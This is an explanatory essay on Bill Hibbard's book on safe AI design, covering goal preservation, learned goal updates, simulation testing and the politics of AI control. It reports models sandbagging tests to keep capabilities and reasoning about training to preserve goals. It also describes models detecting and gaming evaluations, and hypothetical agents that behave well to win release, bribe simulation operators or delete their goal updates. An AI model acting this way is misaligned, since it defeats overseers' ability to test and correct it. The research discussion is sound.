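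In his 2012 paper on unintended behaviors, Hibbard proposed letting present people judge the future. In the book, he turns this idea into a utility function with three arguments, u(hₘ, hₓ, h′). The agent learns its model from the history hₘ, and people as they are at the end of the history hₓ judge the future h′. If hₓ is set equal to hₘ, the judges are the people who were alive when the agent learned its model. The agent can't go back and change them, so it gains nothing by making their future selves easier to please.

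The repair works only if the modeled people notice what is wrong in the simulated future. They visit only a short interval at its end, so they might meet contented people without learning that the agent had operated on those people's brains. Hibbard argues that an immersive tour can reveal a lot about people's health, freedom and happiness. It would probably expose a catastrophe, but a subtle change of personality is harder to spot. If the modeled people missed such a change and rated the rewired future at 0.9, the agent would again prefer rewiring to the cure.

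### Goals that go out of date

Keeping the same judges forever creates another problem. People's values change as they become richer and better educated, and Hibbard compares an agent that kept serving their old values to a present-day world run on the prejudices of past centuries. The agent's model also improves as it observes more, and a utility function computed from an early model contains that model's mistakes. The agent therefore has to update its goal.

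Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 shows why an agent might not cooperate. Suppose that an agent's policy, π, chooses both the next action and the policy that will run afterwards, so that the agent can replace itself at any step. It judges the results by its current utility function:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′), where π(h) = ⟨a′, π′⟩   (8.1)

The ideal agent, π*, always chooses the action and next policy that together have the highest value. According to the proposition, π* will never replace itself if it has enough computing power for its equations, the environment affects it only through observations, and it changes policy only for a strict improvement.

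The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the agent would do strictly better by switching to another policy. The value of switching is an average over the observations that might come next, so the other policy must be worth more than π* after at least one of them. The utility at that moment is the same under both policies, so the advantage must come from what the other policy chooses next. But π* already chooses the best available pair of action and next policy, so this is impossible.

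For instance, an agent that values health expects a successor that values only wealth to neglect health, so it gives that successor a low score. The proposition does not stop the agent from learning facts, because updating its model from its history is part of the agent's definition, not an action it chooses for the sake of utility.

Designers could write regular goal updates into the agent's definition in the same way. But the agent would still choose its actions by its current goal, and might calculate that its best action was to delete the updates. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. Muehlhauser and Helm warn of the same problem with rules outside a machine's goals.

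Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls one case of goal corruption "motivated value selection" and illustrates it with an absurd example. An agent gives a 50% chance to the view that baking cakes is right and a 50% chance to the view that killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If they answer "cake", it will bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 by its present values. If they answer "death", it will cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. The agent doesn't ask, because without an answer it will cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5.

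The agent mistakenly judges its future actions by its present values. If it judged each outcome by the values it would hold by then, asking would be worth 2, and it would ask. But this correction fails if the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake", because asking is then worth 1 while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. Armstrong considers a rule that no action may change how likely the agent thinks any goal is to turn out correct, even given other facts. He also describes an "indifferent" agent, which pursues one goal until its programmers change it and then pursues the new one. This agent gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change.

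Real models have begun to show signs of this conflict. Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on tests to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. Højmark and Newman described something closer to goal preservation in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). While reading transcripts of Apollo's standard evaluations, they noticed GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoning about how training would change later models. In some cases it reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely, and it considered this when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to do so, and the tasks didn't mention training.

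In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could help a model with bad goals keep them by behaving well during training. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of earlier habits of reasoning about how to earn reward in training. Both cases resemble Hibbard's outdated goals, because a model acts to influence how others will change it. They are much weaker than Proposition 8.1, which describes an ideal agent that always keeps its goal. They also involve developers changing a model from outside, whereas Hibbard's updates are part of the agent's own program.

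### Learning the updates

Hibbard's solution is an agent that learns from its past what values it will calculate for its actions. He first proposed this in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014) for agents that can increase their computing power. An agent can't calculate what it would do with a faster computer, because it would need the faster computer to do the calculation. But if its average score has risen after every past upgrade, it can predict that another upgrade will help. In an email to the researcher Benja Fallenstein, Hibbard (2015) explained that the same method answers Armstrong's problem, because the function the agent learns can include how its goal changes.

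The agent goes back over its history up to the present step, t. For each past action, i, it adds up the discounted utility of everything that has happened since:

value of action i = [Σⱼ γʲ⁻ⁱ · u(hᵢ₋₁, hᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)] / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹), with j running from i to t   (from 8.14)

The first two arguments of u mean that the agent uses the model it had just before the action and the judgment of people as they were then. The division adjusts for recent actions having had less time to show results. The agent then finds the most probable program that would produce these values from the actions, uses it to predict the value of each possible next action, and takes the one with the highest predicted value. Hibbard told Muehlhauser that this is the formal counterpart of DeepMind's Atari player, which learned to predict the game score each move would lead to.

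The judges change from one action to the next. People as they were at step 99 judge the action at step 100, and people as they were at step 199 judge the action at step 200. A program that fits the whole list must therefore capture how the scoring changes over time. The agent learns the updating procedure as part of its goal, so the updates no longer conflict with what it is trying to maximize.

This removes a motive for deleting the updates but doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep them. Hibbard acknowledges that Proposition 8.1 doesn't cover an agent of this kind. The agent also needs relevant experience to learn from, so Hibbard suggests a training period in which its designers force upgrades, damage and acts of self-protection on it to teach it their effects. The designers couldn't reasonably let it practice rewiring humanity, so it would have to infer the value of doing so from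 milder cases.

### The filter

Moving the judges forward in time gives the agent a new reason to alter people, since the people it alters today will be its judges tomorrow. Hibbard therefore adds a filter. For each past action, the agent values the same later events twice, once by the judgment of people just before the action and once by the judgment of people at some later step, n:

δ(i−1, n) = value as judged at step n − value as judged at step i−1   (8.15)

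Both calculations use the same events, discounting and model, so any difference in their results comes from a change in the people. If people rate the events higher after the action than before it, the agent sets the action's value to 0 (equation 8.16). For example, rewiring people so that they rate the same events 1.0 instead of 0.1 gets a value of 0.

Hibbard offers three versions of the test and leaves the choice to the designer. The strictest version rejects an action if the difference is positive at any later step. The second rejects it only if the average difference is positive. The third gives more weight to later steps. The two looser versions would let the agent win people over for a while, as long as they later turned against the results strongly enough.

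Education shows the problem with all three. Suppose the agent teaches a population to read. People would have rated the results at 0.6 beforehand, but once they can read, they rate the same results at 0.8. Because the difference is positive, the agent values the teaching at 0, and if doing nothing would score 0.5, it does nothing. Yet Hibbard names education and the reduction of poverty as major causes of progress in human values, and he expects an advanced AI to provide more of both.

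The filter also penalizes actions for changes they did not cause. If someone else's advertising campaign makes people rate everything a little higher, then under the strictest version, every action the agent took before the campaign fails the test, even those that had nothing to do with it. A better filter would compare people after an action with people as they would have been without it, which the agent's model could at least estimate. This would allow the unrelated actions but still reject the reading lessons, because the lessons did change what people value. To let the agent teach people but not rewire them, its designers would have to decide which ways of changing someone's mind are legitimate, which they can't determine from the difference between two ratings.

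## Testing AI in simulation, and the politics of who controls it

Hibbard's finished design has eight parts, including the filter, and he feels an "ethical obligation" to point out how complex it has become. Five others are the model-based utility function, the learned human values, the three-argument utility function, the curve that favors dissatisfied people, and self-modeling. The seventh is a random element in the agent's choices, which makes it harder for a rival to predict and exploit the agent. The last is a set of checking routines that the agent can use when it considers running its program on outside hardware or replacing part of it with a faster version. Hibbard makes these checks optional because a compulsory step, like compulsory goal updates, could conflict with what the agent is trying to maximize.

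Hibbard writes that such a complex proposal "is likely to contain errors" and that its ethical properties are very unlikely to be proved. A proof about how the agent treats people would have to be about the world, which the agent can model only approximately. Its observations and computing power are limited, and it must start with an arbitrary assumption about which models are likely. Even the laws of physics that govern its hardware are unsettled.

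Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox argued in 2013 that building AI above human level without a provably safe design risks disaster. Hibbard instead proposed estimating the probability of failure and trying to reduce it. Designers would keep the acting agent switched off until the estimated errors in its model and utility function were small enough. They would also test the agent, as chip makers test processors even after proving a design correct.

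### Running the agent inside a model of the world

Hibbard, in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, described a test system in 2012, and the book extends it to agents that don't use utility functions. The observing agent from his two-stage design first learns the most probable model of the world and its people. The designers then connect the AI they want to test to this model instead of to the world:

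a′ = π′(h′)   (9.3)

o′ occurs with probability ρ′(o′ | h′a′)   (9.4)

The primes mark simulated versions of actions, observations and histories. The proposed agent, π′, chooses an action based on its simulated history. The model then generates an observation at random according to its probabilities. These two steps repeat until a preset end time. Because chance affects every step, the designers run the simulation many times to get a sample of possible futures.

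Nobody looks at the results until the simulation is complete. To display them, Hibbard would combine features of Google Earth with those of his program Vis5D, which let scientists explore weather simulations in three dimensions, move forward and backward in time, and compare several forecasts side by side. A designer could zoom in on a town, move decades ahead and see icons whose colors and shapes showed how people were doing. The system would also calculate statistics about health, wealth and intelligence.

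Hibbard's simulations show the futures that an agent would aim for, given its model of the world. They don't have to predict what will actually happen to be useful. For example, if designers tell an agent to make people happy and then see a simulated population with rewired brains, they have found a fault in the goal, even if the agent could never carry out the plan in reality.

However, the test can't reveal mistakes in the model, because the model is also the simulated world. Hibbard's agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer would dry its hair in the simulation and come to no harm. Designers could also miss a rare disaster. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in each run, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 runs. The 2012 paper leaves open how to do these calculations with a realistic amount of computing power.

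### Behaving well in order to get out

The agent may work out that it is in a test, since its model of the world may include the fact that people built the test system. If its goal concerned the real world, it would have a reason to behave well until the designers released it. Hibbard therefore defines the test agent's goal only in terms of the simulation. An agent whose only goal is the health of simulated people gains nothing from release itself. He warns against picturing it as a prisoner, because a human prisoner wants things in the outside world.

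The outside world could still be useful to this agent, because real people operate the simulation. In Hibbard's example, the agent writes a message inside the simulated world, offering to work for the users in the real world if they change the simulation in its favor. He therefore wants every run to finish before anyone looks at it, so that the users read any such offer too late to change the simulation.

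The 2012 paper has a further safeguard that the book's version lacks. The agent's utility is 0 at every step after the end time, so it ignores those steps when it plans. This makes the end of each run misleading, because a real agent would still have a future to plan for. With a discount of 0.99, at each of roughly the last 230 steps, the cutoff removes more than a tenth of the utility the agent could otherwise plan for. Hibbard recommends running the simulation past the period that the designers care about.

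Delaying the viewing stops the agent from acting through the users, but an agent that found a flaw in the simulation software could still alter its simulated world during the run. The philosopher David Chalmers concluded in 2010 that information would inevitably flow both ways between a simulated world and the real one. Hibbard wrote in the 2012 paper that he did not claim these issues were "completely resolved".

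Confining a goal to a simulation is also hard with current language models. Hibbard's designers write the utility function themselves, so they can substitute simulated histories for real ones in it. Developers of current language models train them on examples and feedback, and don't write down a goal that they could confine this way.

These models are also good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They measured how often a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues also cite Apollo Research, which found in 2025 that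 Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed.

A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured changed their scores substantially. A false description moved the scores in the opposite direction from a true one.

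In some newer results, simply telling a model about testing did change its behavior. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, set a trap that invited models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating from 57% to just 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

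cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to figures from Anthropic's own audits. In 43% of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI has found that models' reasoning about their situation increased while it was training o3 and newer models to be more capable.

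None of these findings contradicts Hibbard's argument, because none of the models had a goal confined to a simulation. The findings show what can happen without that restriction. Li and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, that a model may behave badly in a test because it thinks simulated actions have no consequences. Hibbard's agent wouldn't do this, since its goal covers only simulated consequences.

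Hibbard considers the people running the test a greater danger than the AI inside it. Even if the agent doesn't bribe them, they will realize that it could serve their private purposes if they let it act in the real world. He suggests learning from the management of nuclear weapons, where people may also be the weakest link. He also wants the test results to be public.

### A company that knows everyone

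Hibbard expects researchers to solve the technical problems and thinks the greatest risks of AI are political. His main example is the company Omniscience, whose chief executive could not define harm.

Omniscience supplies everyone with an electronic companion that orders food, plays chess, gives directions to the car and makes conversation. The companions all connect to one central AI, which learns who knows whom and how people influence one another. It can predict which ideas will spread and work out how to promote the ones that help the company. Even if neither the executive nor the AI has any malice, an AI told to maximize profits might start a public movement against regulating AI, encourage people to become addicted to their companions, and shift the blame for any harm onto others.

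Hibbard contrasts this AI with a self-driving car, whose model of the streets is a small part of what its passengers know. Engineers can program the car to wait for a cyclist because they understand everything in its model. Nobody could add similar safeguards to a model of billions of relationships. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), Hibbard proposed measuring a mind's intelligence by the number of people it can know well. A human can know about 200, and he expected large servers to eventually know billions.

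Hibbard thought companions like these would probably be available by about 2030. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI chatbots every week, so AI systems that converse with a large share of humanity have arrived before then. But such wide use is not evidence that any company has combined these conversations into a model of society and used it to steer politics.

Hibbard's own design would need the same intimate knowledge of everyone. He concedes that it would also manipulate people, and would do so subtly if they disliked obvious manipulation. He defends it by arguing that if intrusion and manipulation are inevitable, an AI that serves human values is better than one that serves profit. In the preface he calls the design "collectivist and intrusive" and says it doesn't match his "somewhat libertarian" political instincts.

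### When money buys intelligence

Hibbard argues that people today differ much less in intelligence than in wealth. In 2008 he pointed out that computers had matched the chess skill that set Garry Kasparov apart from most people, but were far behind in the language and movement skills that Kasparov shared with them. This rough equality will end if money can buy intelligence, either as AI or as improvements to the buyer's own brain. People who buy greater intelligence will then earn more money, which they can use to buy more intelligence.

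In his interview with Muehlhauser, Hibbard predicted that intelligence would come to follow a power law, as the sizes of ships and computers do. IQ scores now follow a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, on which fewer than one person in ten billion would reach 200. On a power law in which minds become four times rarer each time their size doubles, one mind in a million would be at least a thousand times as large as the smallest. (Test makers scale IQ scores to fit a normal curve, so the curve alone proves little about brains. The chess example is better evidence.)

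The feedback loop depends on the best minds remaining expensive. If everyone could buy the same AI, money would make less difference. But Omniscience shows how inequality could persist even then, because everyone gets a companion but only the company controls the AI behind it.

Hibbard expects the most intelligent minds to discuss the future in languages that ordinary people could never learn. He told Muehlhauser that this could effectively end democracy, though an AI that took account of everyone's values might take democracy's place. In the scenario he considers most likely, ordinary people can't compete but live comfortably through the compassion of the most intelligent. The book also gives reasons to doubt this, citing a 1996 paper in which Susan Fiske and Eric Dépret found that powerful people make less effort to learn about others and rely more on stereotypes.

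In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) had already warned that intelligent machines could reverse a long trend toward equality, and called for a broad political movement to regulate the machines' motives. In 2008 he said such a movement should seek a new social contract. He argued that the existing one assumes people have roughly equal intelligence, similar motives and limited lives, and that technology will undermine all three assumptions. The law already gives children and people with severe mental disabilities a different status, so he thought much larger differences in intelligence would certainly lead to different rights.

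Hibbard proposed a contract under which a mind could become much more intelligent than a normal human only if it valued the long-term life satisfaction of every other intelligent mind. The contract would apply to people with enhanced brains as well as to machines. He wanted regulated development because he thought a ban was politically impossible and complete freedom was more dangerous than letting people experiment with nuclear weapons.

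The contract has the same flaw as Hibbard's 2001 plan. The book's utility function could replace that plan's goal, but regulators would still have to check the values of minds more intelligent than their own.

### Who the AI works for

The book's utility function gives everyone equal weight, but its owners could change that. Hibbard writes the alternative like this, with c(d) as the weight of person d and u_d as that person's rating:

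u = Σ c(d) · u_d, where the weights add up to 1   (simplified from 10.2)

A company could set the weights in proportion to the shares each person owns. Suppose its founder rates future A at 1 and future B at 0.5, while everyone else rates A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. With equal weights, the agent chooses B. If the founder's weight is more than about 29% of the total, it chooses A even though everyone else prefers B. This version also leaves out the curve that gave extra help to dissatisfied people.

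Hibbard told Muehlhauser that unequal weights might reward the people who develop AI, though the book warns that they would create extreme inequality. In the same interview he admitted that the connection between the technical chapters and the political one is weak. The weights show why, since the equations don't require them to be equal and the repairs work just as well when the list of people includes only one person. An agent that never deludes itself or tampers with its judges would serve a dictator more reliably than a flawed agent.

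Having several AI systems would avoid giving one system absolute power, but Hibbard calls the choice between one and several "a real dilemma". Systems with different owners would compete, and nobody can predict how that would affect people. Developers close to building a superintelligent system might also neglect ethics to finish it. He considers forbidding each system from taking any action that lowers a person's rating too far, but expects such limits to be hard to enforce on competing systems. The systems might decide to cooperate and negotiate a shared utility function. A single system would avoid the competition, but the temptation to abuse it would be enormous. Robot soldiers add to the danger, because a small group could use them to rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers.

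### Transparency and mandatory standards

Whether there is one system or several, Hibbard wants the law to treat AI developers as representatives of humanity, much as elected officials represent voters. Developers could put their own interests first, so he wants the design and management of AI to be open to the public. The public could understand a list of whose values count and by how much, though not a model of billions of relationships. Publishing a complete design is risky, however, because anyone with enough computing power could run it with different weights.

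Hibbard told Muehlhauser that it would be absurd to license explosives but leave the development of AI above human level unregulated. He thought some regulation would be inevitable once the public understood the issue, but he worried about its quality. The US banking law of 1933 had 37 pages and the one passed in 2010 had 848, which he blamed on lawyers protecting the groups it affected. AI companies would have lawyers and AI to help them complicate the rules. Hibbard had rejected rules for AI itself because they are ambiguous, and his plan to regulate developers has the same problem. He put his hope in an educated public, which he thought had improved car safety.

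By October 2019 Hibbard was more critical of the industry. In his note on Russell's book, he argued that one aim of the many voluntary AI ethics efforts was to take the place of mandatory standards. He wrote that "humanity needs mandatory standards", and above all needs developers to be open about how their systems work and what they use them for.

The United States has not yet passed such a law, but members of Congress have proposed bills on frontier AI, including one that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 to create a mandatory federal evaluation program. Hibbard's social contract would go further by also regulating an AI's goals and whom it serves.

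### Life after scarcity

If the politics go well, machines will do all the work and people will need another source of income. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested gradually lowering the US Social Security retirement age to birth. In 2008 Hibbard noted that the Social Security trustees expected productivity growth to slow, which led to proposals to raise the retirement age.

Hibbard expects AI to improve food, music, jokes and even trashy television. People will be able to become characters in films, which he thinks will be very addictive, though technology may also help them resist the addiction. He calls all this "really great bread and circuses" and does not want it to be humanity's main purpose. As a child he lay awake wondering why anything exists, and he hopes that AI will help people find the answer. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had argued that leaving certain decisions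 to computers offends human dignity. Hibbard replies that dignity requires people to try to understand existence, and that they need AI to do it.

This hope is hard to reconcile with his forecast that most people will be spectators of science, unable to follow the most intelligent minds. His technology could raise everyone's intelligence, but whether it does depends on who can afford it. His utility function doesn't favor science either. An agent that followed it would only investigate why the universe exists if people gave high enough ratings to futures in which it did so.
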